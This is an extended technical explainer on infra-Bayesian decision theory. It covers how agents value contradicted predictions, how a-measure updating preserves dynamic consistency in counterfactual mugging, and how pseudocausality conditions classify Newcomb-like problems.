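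| Encoding | Worst-case value of left | Worst-case value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution | 0.4006 | 0.999 | right |
| Two distributions, going right brings rays | 0.4 | 0 | left |
| Two distributions, rays are rare accidents | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | right |

In the third encoding the agent goes right for a good reason. Updating every distribution separately, which Pires defends for events in general, would fail here. Under the first distribution, everyone who goes right has been hit by a ray, so rescaling makes the ray certain and right gets 0. Under the second, the same happens to left. Both actions would then have a worst case of 0, so two accidents, each with a probability of one in a thousand, would erase the difference between the paths. Conditioning with the value 1 instead leaves each accident at its original weight of 0.001.

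### Acting against predictions of oneself

The first encoding shows that these agents are, in general, drawn to any action that their beliefs make improbable. If every distribution in the set gives an action a probability of at most 0.5, the action is worth at least 0.5, even if taking it always leads to the worst outcome. Decision theorists call this diagonalising, after the arguments in logic that construct an object that differs from every entry on a list.

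A single distribution that gives the action a high probability is enough to remove the attraction. That distribution loses little weight when the agent conditions on the action, so it is likely to supply the worst case, and the agent then judges the action by its consequences. Appel therefore advises leaving the agent's choice open in its beliefs, with at least one distribution in the set for each action it might take.

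Such uncertainty also suits the agent's situation, because the agent can read its own predictions, compute a little further and do something else. This makes it an adversary with more computing power than was used to make the predictions.

If an agent has several hypotheses, a few that deny it a choice do little harm. Suppose it gives 10% of its prior to a hypothesis on which it never takes a certain action, and 90% to one that leaves the choice open but gives the action utility 0. The action's value is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, which will seldom be enough for the agent to choose it. If the agent takes the action anyway, the hypothesis that ruled it out loses its weight. With an infinite reward, the same 10% would outweigh everything else. Conditioning in the infinite version removes every distribution that gives the action a probability below 1, and an action with no distributions left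 has infinite value.

Two older approaches also make an agent act against confident predictions of its own behaviour. One uses proofs. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an idealised agent that can determine whether any given statement of arithmetic has a proof. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take action a, the utility is u" and takes the action with the highest u. Suppose it can choose between 5 and 10. If it can prove that it will not take the 10, then it can also prove "if I take the 10, the utility is 0", because a conditional with a false first part is true. If the agent finds that proof first, it takes the 5.

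This failure can be self-fulfilling. The argument above shows that if "the agent takes the 5" is provable, then the agent takes the 5. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a statement is true whenever it is provable, the system can also prove the statement. So the system can prove that the agent takes the 5, and the agent does.

Vladimir Nesov suggested a remedy known as playing chicken with the universe. The agent first checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action, and if it can, it takes that action at once. Since arithmetic proves no falsehoods about what the agent does, no such proof exists, and the agent never has to act on this rule.

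Benson-Tilsen found a version of this remedy that closely resembles the infra-Bayesian one. The agent tries the possible utilities of each action in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. If it provably doesn't take an action, every utility for that action is provable, so it keeps the first one in the order, which therefore serves as the value of a contradiction. Benson-Tilsen proved that when the agent knows only its actions and the possible outcomes, the only search orders that guarantee the best available result are those that begin with infinity or the highest possible utility. With a lower first entry, the agent in some cases rejects the best action.

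Modal decision theory does this reasoning in provability logic. It assigns the highest utility to an action that would contradict what the agent can prove, and it needs no separate chicken rule. Appel regards modal decision theory as a special case of the infra-Bayesian framework.

The other approach replaces proofs with logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. A logical inductor works like a market in which traders bet on the statements. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* returns to the choice between 5 and 10. A rich trader can bet that taking the 10 would turn out badly, with the bet counting only if the agent takes the 10. The agent believes the market and takes the 5. The bet is then void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same next time.

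The usual remedy is for the agent to take each action with some small probability ε, so that it sees what happens. This solves the problem of 5 and 10, but some actions are disastrous even once. It can also mislead the agent about predictors. Suppose the agent would get a much larger reward if the predictor expected it to take the 5, and the predictor knows no more than the agent does. The predictor cannot foresee the random trials, so its expectation is unrelated to what the agent takes in them. The agent learns that taking the 10 always gives more, so it takes the 10 and loses the larger reward. Predictable trials would not solve this, according to *Predictable Exploration*, because if the logical inductor can easily predict the action, its estimates for the other actions become unreliable again.

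Proof-based agents react only when an action is provably ruled out, and logical-inductor agents only when its probability is close to zero. Conditioning with the value 1 has a graded effect, because the bonus for an action is the probability that the agent assigns to doing something else. Each action has a definite value without random trials, even an action that the agent is certain not to take. But an infra-Bayesian agent with badly chosen beliefs can be drawn to an action that it merely thought unlikely. Benson-Tilsen's criticism of playing chicken, that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, also applies here, because an infra-Bayesian agent does best when its beliefs don't predict its choices.

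### How far the derivation answers the objection

If an agent represents its beliefs as sets, ranks options by their worst case and conditions on its actions without rescaling, then a contradicted prediction must have the highest value on the scale. Benson-Tilsen derived the same two candidates for this value, infinity and the maximum, from quite different assumptions. Appel and Kosoy therefore did not simply pick the value to suit their examples, although the derivation does not determine whether the scale should have an upper limit.

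The encoding also depends on the modeller's judgement about which event counts as the agent's action. Suppose that rays affect only an agent that sets out to go left, and send it right with probability 0.3. Setting out to go left then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so going right is better at 0.5. But if the agent conditions on the direction in which it actually moves, the 0.3 probability of being struck counts as a contradiction, left is worth 0.28 + 0.3 = 0.58, and the agent chooses left. Conditioning on what the agent sets out to do gives the correct value of 0.28.

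The modeller must also supply the consequences of each action. Appel shows that conditioning exactly reproduces a belief about the world only if that belief combines complete uncertainty about which policy the agent will follow with an account of what would happen under each policy. That account is a list of counterfactuals, and conditioning only retrieves them. Soares and Fallenstein complained that decision theory had no satisfactory account of where such counterfactuals come from. The second and third encodings of the cosmic ray problem differ on whether going right causes the rays, and the agent cannot use the rule for scoring contradictions to determine which encoding is true.

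## How updating preserves the policy chosen in advance

An agent that has chosen the best policy at the outset could look up each action, without revising its beliefs or straying from its plan. But three flashes of a light already allow 16,384 policies, and a longer problem allows far too many to compare in advance. The agent then needs to take in each observation, set aside the part of the problem that is over, and plan the rest as the best policy chosen at the outset would have. Decision theorists call this property dynamic consistency.

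A Bayesian agent in an ordinary environment is dynamically consistent. Kosoy explained on AXRP that an agent whose beliefs are plain sets of probability distributions lacks this property. If it updates each distribution in the set separately, it may abandon its plan. Appel and Kosoy introduced a-measures to prevent this.

### What separate updating leaves out

Appel and Kosoy illustrate the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them:

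- In Copy, it gets 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" after tails is best in Copy and does no harm in Reverse Heads, so the agent only has to choose what to say after heads.

| Plan | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
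| "Tails" after tails, "heads" after heads | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" after both | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent therefore plans to say "tails" both times. Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 0.5, so separate updating does not favour either. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, while "tails" is worth 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

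With a small change in the payoffs, separate updating makes the agent break its plan. Suppose that saying "heads" after heads earns 0.1 in Reverse Heads instead of 0. Before the toss, the better plan is still to say "tails" whichever way the coin lands, by 0.5 to 0.3. But after heads, under separate updating, saying "heads" has a worst case of 0.1 and saying "tails" has a worst case of 0, so the agent says "heads".

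Separate updating ignores what the agent would have received if the coin had landed tails. The tails branch was worth 1 in Copy but only 0.5 in Reverse Heads. A bad result after heads therefore does less damage to the agent's overall expectation in Copy, and the agent took this into account when it chose its original plan.

### The update rule

Let h be the sequence of observations so far. The measure m in an a-measure (m, b) splits into the weight on histories that begin with h, written m_h, and the weight on all other histories, written m_other. The update is

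(m, b) → (m_h, b + m_other(U)),

where m_other(U) is the sum of each excluded history's weight times its utility. The agent stops assigning weight to the branches that did not happen, but it adds their contribution to expected utility to b. These branches keep their actual utilities, whereas weight removed by conditioning on the agent's own action counts as 1.

In the coin example, both environments keep a weight of 0.5 on heads. Copy gets b = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and Reverse Heads gets b = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With the original payoffs, saying "heads" is now worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in Copy and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. These are the same four values as before the toss, so the agent says "tails" as planned.

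The agent can then rescale so that values after h again run from 0 to 1. Let "low" be the smallest worst-case value of any continuation if every history after h had utility 0. Let "high" be the largest worst-case value of any continuation if every history after h had utility 1. The agent subtracts low from every b and then divides both parts of every a-measure by high − low. In the coin example, low is 0.25 and high is 0.75. After rescaling, saying "tails" has a worst-case value of 0.5 and saying "heads" has 0.

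If the set contains only one probability distribution, high − low is the probability of h. Subtracting low removes all of b, so the update reduces to Bayes' rule. The other branches don't affect a Bayesian's choice because they add the same amount to every option. With several a-measures, the other branches can add a different amount to each a-measure, and subtracting a single number from all of them preserves those differences.

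Aryal and colleagues programmed this rule into their agent. The update before rescaling is linear, so it creates no new corners in a set of a-measures, and the program needs to store and update only the existing ones. To check the rule, they gave the agent a single a-measure and compared it with a Bayesian agent on four problems in which each agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines. The two agents' results were identical, which confirms that the program recovers Bayes' rule. The comparison cannot test the extra term b, because b makes no difference when there is only one a-measure.

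### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, what the agent does in one branch depends on its payoff in the other. Omega, a perfect predictor that the agent knows to be honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after heads. Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging*, with heads and tails swapped.

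An agent that would pay gains $4,950 on average, while one that would refuse gains nothing. Before the toss, nearly everyone would want to be the kind of agent that pays. But Omega makes its request only after the coin has landed heads, when the agent can no longer win the $10,000. Whether or not the agent pays, in Nesov's words, "nothing else will happen differently in reality as a result". An agent following either causal or evidential decision theory would refuse.

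Gelb's model assigns utility 1 to gaining $10,000 and 0 to losing $100, so neither gaining nor losing money has utility 100/10,100, or about 0.0099. If Omega predicts correctly, paying has expected utility 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and refusing has 0.0099. The hard-coded policy can also be wrong, and an agent that contradicts it after heads gets utility 1 for that half of the probability. A wrong prediction therefore gives a payer 0.50495 and a refuser 1. Both values are higher than under a correct prediction, so the adversary chooses to predict correctly, and the worst-case values before the toss are 0.5 for paying and 0.0099 for refusing.

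Gelb's calculation stops there. The next one only applies Appel and Kosoy's update rule to Gelb's model, but it does not appear in Gelb's exposition or in their posts.

When the coin lands heads, updating leaves each environment with a weight of 0.5 on the heads branch and moves the value of the tails branch into b. If the environment's hard-coded policy is to pay, tails would have brought $10,000, so b = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the policy is to refuse, tails would have brought nothing, so b = 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.00495.

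| Agent's action after heads | Paying hard-coded | Refusing hard-coded | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.00495 = 0.50495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.0099 + 0.00495 = 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Before rescaling, the two worst-case values are the same as they were before the toss. Rescaling preserves their order, so the agent pays. With low at 0.00495 and high at 0.50495, the rescaled value is about 0.99 for paying and about 0.0099 for refusing.

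Suppose instead that the agent drops the tails branch and rescales the rest to total 1. Paying is worth 0 where paying is hard-coded and 1 where refusing is, so its worst case is 0. Refusing is worth 1 where paying is hard-coded and 0.0099 where refusing is, so its worst case is 0.0099. The agent therefore refuses and keeps its $100. Its model of Omega and its rule for contradictions are unchanged, so the different decision comes entirely from the missing values of b.

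The paying agent's measure gives no weight to tails, so the agent does not expect its payment to bring it $10,000. But the two environments differ in how well the agent would have done after tails, and its action now determines which of them is the worst case. If it refuses, the worst case is the environment in which Omega predicted refusal and the agent would have received nothing after tails.

For the agent to pay, a contradiction only has to be better than keeping the $100, whereas in XOR blackmail the decision depends on giving contradictions a value very close to 1. If a contradiction has utility c, a payer whom the environment mispredicts gets 0.5c + 0.00495, which is more than the refuser's 0.0099 as long as c is above 0.0099.

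### Why the earlier and later selves agree

In 2020 Appel and Kosoy proved that the update rule is dynamically consistent in general. Their theorem covers any belief function that meets their technical conditions, any observed history h, and any fixed plan for every situation outside h. After updating on h, the agent ranks any two ways of continuing in the same order as it would have ranked the corresponding complete policies at the outset. If it is indifferent between the continuations, it would have been indifferent between those policies too.

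The proof idea is short. Before the update, an a-measure gives a policy the value m(U) + b. Splitting the histories into those that begin with h and the others turns this into

m_h(U) + [m_other(U) + b].

The bracket is exactly the new b, so the update regroups the terms without changing the total. Every a-measure gives the policy the same value as before, and the minimum over the set is therefore also the same. Rescaling then subtracts one number from every value and divides by another, which gives

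value at the outset = low + (high − low) × value after the update.

For paying in counterfactual mugging, this is 0.00495 + 0.5 × 0.9901 = 0.5. As long as high is greater than low, a continuation that is better after the update was also better at the outset.

After the update, the belief function still takes the complete policy as its input. To evaluate a continuation, the agent combines it with its plan for the other branches and looks up the a-measures for the resulting policy. Without this step, the agent could not represent a predictor that had reacted to what the agent was about to do.

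In economics, dynamic consistency is usually an axiom, and *Inertial Updating* (2023) gives a standard version. If two plans differ in their consequences only if an event E occurs, the agent must prefer one of them beforehand exactly when it prefers that plan after learning that E has occurred. An agent that also satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility must update by Bayes' rule whenever E had positive probability.

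Economists have generally found the axiom too demanding for agents that hold sets of distributions. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) describes violations of it as "an unavoidable cost" of any procedure that can handle every set of distributions and every event. The paper also assumes consequentialism, which in economics means that once E has occurred, the agent compares its options only by what they lead to given E. Appel and Kosoy keep dynamic consistency by giving up this assumption. An agent that pays Omega after heads violates consequentialism, because paying is worse than refusing in every outcome still possible after the toss.

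The theorem also takes the plan for the other branches as given. It ensures that an agent that has found the best policy will not want to leave it, but it does not help the agent find that policy. Suppose the agent's policy in the coin example is to say "heads" after both results, which has a worst-case value of 0.25. Changing only what it says after tails leaves the value at 0.25, and changing only what it says after heads lowers it to 0. An agent that reconsiders one branch at a time therefore has no reason to change anything, although saying "tails" after both would be worth 0.5.

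### What the agent has to know

Unlike a Bayesian, an infra-Bayesian agent needs its utility function for every update, because b records the utility of the branches it has ruled out. Two agents might agree on every probability and see the same coin land heads, but still have different a-measures afterwards because they would have valued the tails branch differently, so neither could simply adopt the other's updated beliefs. If an agent's goals changed after the toss, its b would still be in terms of the old goals.

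The agent also has to know what it would have done in the branches it did not reach. In counterfactual mugging this is easy, because there is nothing to decide after tails. In the example with Copy and Reverse Heads, the best choice after heads depends on what the agent would have said after tails. An agent that would have said "tails" after tails should say "tails" after heads, as the table showed. For an agent that would have said "heads" after tails, b is 0 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Saying "heads" after heads then has a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" has a worst case of 0, so this agent should say "heads".

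The requirement becomes demanding in longer problems. When the light flashes three times and the first flash is red, the agent needs to know what it would have done after each of the seven sequences that begin with green. There are 128 ways of acting on those sequences, and b can be different for each way. The agent has to work out a good plan for a situation it already knows will not arise. Appel and Kosoy treat complete knowledge of one's policy as a theoretical standard and acknowledge that real agents do not meet it.

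Aryal and colleagues' program does not show how an agent could come closer to the standard. It handles only stateless problems, in which the agent faces the same choice every round. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has nothing to learn, so observations do not change its measures. Aryal and colleagues leave problems with several steps to future work.

### Possibilities that the evidence counts against

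Carrying utility over from other branches can have an unwelcome effect. Suppose an agent's set contains two distributions, A and B, for a light that may be red or green. The agent presses the left or the right button if the light is red, and has nothing to decide if it is green.

| | Probability of red | Utility after green | Left after red | Right after red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
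| Distribution B | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The light is red. A gave red fifty times the probability that B did, and if A is right the agent should press left. But b is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 under A and only 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 under B. Pressing left is worth 0.9 under A and 0.099 under B, and pressing right is worth 0.4 under A and 0.109 under B. B is the worst case for both buttons, so the agent presses right, which is worth more under B. B determines the choice even though it gave red a very low probability, because the expected outcome after green is so poor under B.

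This is dynamically consistent, since the agent would also have planned to press right. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* proposes a different rule, under which an agent first uses the observation to judge which of its distributions are still plausible, and then applies Bayes' rule only to those. Unless the threshold for plausibility were very low, the agent would drop B and press left. This would depart from its plan, but according to the paper, the agent might find the departure defensible because it has learned something about which distribution to trust.

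If B gave red a probability of zero, the infra-Bayesian agent would not care which button it pressed. Both would have a worst case of 0.1, even though the red light had refuted B. High and low would be equal, so rescaling would divide by zero. The standard axiom also has a gap at zero probability, because it does not restrict beliefs after an event that the agent had considered impossible. *Inertial Updating* calls this a major drawback of the standard model.

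The infra-Bayesian remedy is to treat A and B as separate hypotheses with prior probabilities, instead of putting both into one set. With equal prior probabilities, the original table gives pressing left an average of about 0.50 and pressing right about 0.25, so the agent presses left. Appel and Kosoy proved a counterpart of Bayes' theorem for such mixtures. After an observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by that hypothesis's high − low, which measures how much still depends on what happens after the observation. If this is zero for a hypothesis, it drops out and the choice depends only on the others. The remedy works only if the agent can assign probabilities to A and B. If it cannot, it has to accept either decisions like this one or a rule that sometimes makes it abandon its plans.

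### Whether the agent has really updated

An agent that pays Omega has arguably not updated at all. It knows the coin landed heads, yet it acts on the value of the tails branch. By the dynamic consistency theorem, it behaves just as it would if it had chosen its policy at the start and never reconsidered.

The agent has updated its predictions, though. Its measure gives weight only to futures that begin with heads, and it would bet accordingly on anything that depends on the coin. The update also simplifies planning, because the agent now has to plan only for what can still happen, and one number in each a-measure contains everything it needs from the other branches. A Bayesian in an ordinary environment also acts as it would have planned to act at the start, so following the original plan doesn't show that an agent has failed to update. The infra-Bayesian agent differs because it still counts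 the branches it has ruled out when it evaluates its options.

The theorem proves that the earlier and later selves agree, but not that they should. A critic can accept the proof and still think that the later self ought to care only about what can still happen. The critic and the agent disagree about whether the $10,000 that the agent would have received after tails should count once the coin has landed heads. This disagreement doesn't come from the later self knowing more, because the earlier self had already planned for heads.

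A symmetric version of the problem helps the case for paying. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 whatever the coin does, and one that always refuses ends up with nothing. The payer doesn't have to accept a loss in one branch for a gain in the other, as it does in the original problem, where paying after heads leaves it $100 poorer than refusing.

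## Pseudocausality: which problems the representation gets right

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that Omega has misjudged has a 50% chance of proving Omega wrong, and in XOR blackmail the chance can be as low as 1%. The set of environments with hard-coded policies gives the right answer in both problems, but it can fail when the chance is zero.

### A full box that never appears

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into Box B before it chooses. Its choice may therefore depend on whether the box is full or empty, so the rule has to specify which case Omega makes its prediction about. In the version that causes the trouble, a perfect Omega puts $1 million in Box B if and only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full, regardless of what the agent would do on seeing it empty.

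The agent has four policies. Gelb assigns utility 1 to $1 million, 0.001 to $1,000 and 0 to nothing.

| On an empty box | On a full box | Value if Omega predicts correctly | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 1 | 0 |
| One-box | Two-box | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | One-box | 1 | 0.001 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 0.001 | 0.001 |

An agent that would one-box on a full box finds it full and gets $1 million. But the construction assigns a value of 0.001 to two-boxing on an empty box, whatever the agent would do with a full one. The agent therefore plans to two-box on an empty box and is indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing on a full one.

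Suppose an agent has the third policy in the table and the adversary hard-codes the fourth, which is to two-box in both cases. In that environment Omega expects the agent to two-box on a full box, so it leaves Box B empty. The agent sees the empty box and takes both boxes, as the hard-coded policy prescribes. The two policies differ only when Box B is full, which Omega's wrong prediction prevents, so no probability mass is lost and the agent gets $1,000.

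A bigger reward for contradictions helped with the employer and the lost wallet, but it doesn't help here because the chance of receiving that reward is exactly zero. Repetition doesn't help either, because the adversary can hard-code the same policy in every episode and the agent's model will predict an empty box each time.

### Three versions of the condition

Appel and Kosoy introduced the term "pseudocausal" in 2020 for beliefs that avoid this problem, and the definition has changed twice since. All three versions refer to the histories a policy could produce. Let C(π) be the set of complete histories in which every action is the one π prescribes, whatever the observations. For example, the history "empty box, take both, receive $1,000" belongs to C(π) for both policies that two-box on an empty box.

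The 2020 version is a condition on the belief function Θ. For all policies π and π′ and every a-measure (m, b):

if (m, b) is in Θ(π), and m gives weight only to histories in C(π′), then (m, b) is also in Θ(π′).

Under these assumptions, π and π′ differ only in situations to which m gives probability zero. The condition requires that such differences have no effect on what can happen. Transparent Newcomb violates this condition. An agent that always two-boxes always finds the box empty. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full would also two-box on seeing an empty box, yet it always finds the box full. Adding the empty box to the second agent's possibilities would satisfy the condition, but it would lower the policy's worst-case value to 0.001, which is the error in the table.

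In 2021 Appel replaced this condition with an inequality. As before, V(π′) is the worst-case value of π′ when the world predicts the agent correctly. Let V(π′ | π) be the value of π′ when the world has predicted π instead. To calculate it, the agent takes the a-measures for π and conditions them on its acting as π′ prescribes, with contradictions worth 1:

V(π′ | π) = the minimum, over pairs (m, b) in Θ(π), of m(U on C(π′)) + m(histories outside C(π′)) + b.

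The belief function is pseudocausal if

V(π′ | π) ≥ V(π′)

for all policies π and π′ and every utility function with values from 0 to 1. This means that a wrong prediction never leaves the agent worse off than a correct one. In transparent Newcomb, if π is to two-box always and π′ is to one-box only on a full box, the left side is 0.001 and the right side is 1.

Appel also gives a version of the inequality in which contradictions have infinite value, so only irrefutable mispredictions matter, as in the 2020 condition. The inequality is stricter if a contradiction has a value of only 1.

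Gelb's 2025 condition applies to a policy-dependent problem ν together with its scores. Let ν^π be the distribution over complete histories when the agent follows π and the world has predicted this correctly. The problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π:

if ν^π gives weight only to histories in C(π*), then π is also optimal.

If the world wrongly predicts a worse policy, an agent that follows π* must have some chance of acting differently from the prediction. Neither of the two optimal policies in transparent Newcomb meets this condition. An agent that would one-box only on a full box can't refute the prediction that it always two-boxes. An agent that would one-box in both cases can't refute the prediction that it would two-box on a full box.

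The first two versions constrain what happens under every policy, including bad ones, and don't depend on the agent's goals. The 2021 inequality contains a utility function, but it has to hold for every utility function. Gelb's version covers only wrong predictions about an optimal policy, so it depends on the utility function, which determines which policies are optimal.

The construction requires Gelb's condition. If the condition fails, for each optimal policy there is a worse policy that the adversary can hard-code without risking a contradiction, so the agent receives only the worse policy's value. No policy then has a worst-case value equal to the true optimum. The agent may still pick an optimal policy, as it could in transparent Newcomb by breaking the tie in the right direction.

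### When the missing outcome is a good one

Gelb also analyses a second version of transparent Newcomb, in which Omega leaves Box B empty if and only if the agent would two-box on seeing it *empty*. The best policy is to one-box on an empty box and two-box on a full one. Omega then fills the box, and the agent takes both boxes for $1,001,000. Gelb assigns utility 1 to this sum, about 0.999 to $1 million and 0 to $1,000.

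| On an empty box | On a full box | Value if Omega predicts correctly | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| One-box | Two-box | 1 | 1 |
| Two-box | One-box | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 0 | 0 |

Every worst-case value is correct, and the agent finds the best policy. A wrong prediction could harm this agent only by leaving Box B empty. Omega leaves it empty only if it expects the agent to two-box on seeing an empty box. But when the agent sees the empty box, it one-boxes, which contradicts the prediction.

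Gelb's condition holds here because every other policy leads to a history in which the best policy would have acted differently. Neither Gelb's exposition nor Appel and Kosoy's posts compare this problem with the two earlier conditions, but a short check shows that it violates both.

Under the best policy, the history "full box, take both, receive $1,001,000" is certain. An agent that always two-boxes would act the same way in that history, so the 2020 condition requires the history to be possible for this agent too. But it is impossible for this agent, because Omega leaves the box empty for anyone who would take both boxes on seeing it empty.

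The violation is harmless because the extra outcome is a good one for the agent. An agent that always two-boxes finds a full box in the environment that hard-codes the best policy, and receives $1,001,000. But another environment in the set pays it only $1,000, and the adversary chooses that one, so the extra outcome doesn't change the minimum.

The 2021 inequality fails only because it has to hold for every utility function. The wrong prediction raises the value of always two-boxing from 0 to 1 for an agent that wants money, but it would be harmful and irrefutable for an agent that wanted to leave with as little as possible. Gelb's condition would fail for that second agent too, so whether a problem is pseudocausal in Gelb's sense depends on the agent's utility function.

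### How much a contradiction has to be worth

When a contradiction is worth only 1, requiring the inequality for every utility function is so demanding that even XOR blackmail fails. A homeowner might assign utility 1 to receiving the letter and paying, and 0 to everything else. Paying is worth 0.99 to this homeowner under a correct prediction, but only 0.01 if the blackmailer expects a refusal, because the letter then arrives with probability 0.01. With the original homeowner's utility function, no wrong prediction lowers the value of either policy.

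Appel therefore defined a graded condition, x-pseudocausality, where x is greater than 0 and at most 1. It requires the inequality only for utility functions that never exceed x, while a contradiction still has utility 1. This is equivalent to letting the utilities of ordinary outcomes range from 0 to 1 and giving a contradiction utility 1/x.

If each Θ(π) is a set of probability distributions, Appel shows that the condition amounts to a trade-off. For all policies π and π′ and every distribution μ in Θ(π),

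μ(histories outside C(π′)) ≥ x · d(μ, Θ(π′)).

The left side is the probability that an agent following π′ refutes the prediction that it follows π. The d on the right measures how much the wrong prediction changes what happens. It is the total variation distance from μ to the nearest distribution in Θ(π′). The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A predictor may therefore be hard to refute as long as its mistakes have little effect.

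Appel doesn't calculate x for the standard problems, but the formula gives it. In Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail, the two policies lead to entirely different histories under correct predictions, so d is 1. The largest possible x is then the smallest chance of refuting a wrong prediction, which is 1 in Newcomb's problem, 0.5 in counterfactual mugging and 0.01 in XOR blackmail. Contradictions worth 1, 2 and 100 respectively would remove every harmful misprediction, whatever the agent's goals.

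In the wallet problem, x is also 0.01. With the applicant's actual utilities, a contradiction worth a little over 70 would be enough to make the adversary predict correctly, because 0.99 × 0.15 + 0.01 × 70.15 = 0.85. In both versions of transparent Newcomb, the smallest chance of refutation is zero and d is still 1, so no value of x works.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal beliefs

Appel and Kosoy distinguish three classes of belief function, each of which contains the one before it.

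A belief function Θ is *causal* if it comes from a set of environments. For each policy π, Θ(π) then contains the results of letting π interact with each environment in the set. The policy affects what happens only through the agent's actions. The simplest case is a single environment, which is the usual Bayesian hypothesis.

A *pseudocausal* belief function comes from a set of distributions over complete histories, which Appel calls destinies. The state of the world doesn't include the agent's policy. To find what could happen under π, the agent conditions the set on the histories in C(π) and counts the rest as contradictions. The agent's choices matter because they make some destinies inconsistent. It can therefore protect itself from a bad destiny by being disposed to contradict it, because that destiny is then no longer the worst case.

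An *acausal* belief function can assign unrelated sets of possibilities to different policies. The state of the world includes the policy, so a predictor can react to any part of the policy. Appel and Kosoy's 2020 theory still excludes some extreme cases by requiring that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. In repeated Newcomb's problem, Omega's decision to fill the box can depend on whether the agent will one-box for the next 100 rounds, but not on whether it will one-box forever. Without this requirement, Appel and Kosoy could not prove that a best policy exists.

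Appel and Kosoy proved that adding the contradiction outcome in the right places turns any pseudocausal belief function into a causal one, and that removing it recovers the original. Sets of environments with contradictions can therefore represent any pseudocausal belief function without loss.

Converting an acausal belief function to a pseudocausal one can lose information. Appel's conversion keeps the histories but drops the record of which policy each belongs to, so the world may now mispredict the agent. In transparent Newcomb, hard-coding policies has this effect, and the resulting beliefs describe a different problem in which Omega can be wrong about the agent.

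The limitation extends beyond Gelb's choice of states. In 2021 Appel proved that, under some technical conditions, every model in which a hidden state changes step by step in response to actions produces pseudocausal beliefs, up to rescaling. If every transition uses probability distributions with total mass 1, the beliefs are causal. To get acausal beliefs from such a model, the agent must condition the initial state on its own policy.

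### Sorting the standard problems

Appel and Kosoy class Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging and Death in Damascus as pseudocausal. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will go to and waits there. For a fee, the agent can choose the city by flipping a coin that Death cannot predict. The agent should pay if the fee is small, since it otherwise dies for certain. As in Newcomb's problem, a wrong prediction is always refutable, because it concerns something the agent is certain to do.

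Newcomb's problem is also causal, because an ordinary environment can produce the same payoffs. "Causal" here describes how the payoffs depend on the policy, not what causes the box to be filled.

The next table applies all three conditions to each problem. Some entries come from Appel and Kosoy or from Gelb, and the others follow from the definitions. The table applies the 2020 condition to the probability distributions alone, without the extra a-measures that Appel and Kosoy's theory adds to each set. Their discussion of transparent Newcomb does the same.

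| Problem | 2020 condition | 2021 inequality, contradictions worth 1 | 2025 condition | Correct choice in one episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus | holds | holds | holds | yes |
| Counterfactual mugging, XOR blackmail | holds | fails | holds | yes |
| Employer and lost wallet | holds | fails | holds | no |
| Transparent Newcomb, depends on the empty box | fails | fails | holds | yes |
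| Transparent Newcomb, depends on the full box | fails | fails | fails | only by luck |

None of the three conditions matches the last column exactly. Gelb's comes closest and is wrong only about the wallet. It requires *some* chance of refuting a harmful prediction. That chance can be too small to matter in one episode but is enough over many, and Gelb uses the condition in a theorem about repeated problems.

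The 2021 inequality does match the last column if it has to hold only for the agent's actual utility function. This narrower form fails in the wallet problem and the full-box version and holds everywhere else. Where it holds, the construction gives each policy its true value. The broader requirement is still useful because it lets one replace a belief function with a set of environments without first knowing the agent's utility function.

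Appel and Kosoy also offer a rule of thumb for problems with perfect predictors. An agent may have to accept a loss in some situation because its willingness to do so affects whether the situation arises. The construction works if this willingness makes a bad situation impossible, but fails if it makes a good situation possible.

The two versions of transparent Newcomb fit this rule. In the first, being willing to give up the extra $1,000 when the box is full makes a full box possible. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent will two-box, the agent never sees the full box, so it can't show that Omega was wrong. In the second, an agent willing to one-box on an empty box, leaving with nothing instead of $1,000, never sees an empty box if Omega predicts correctly. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent will two-box, the agent sees an empty box and can refute the prediction by one-boxing.

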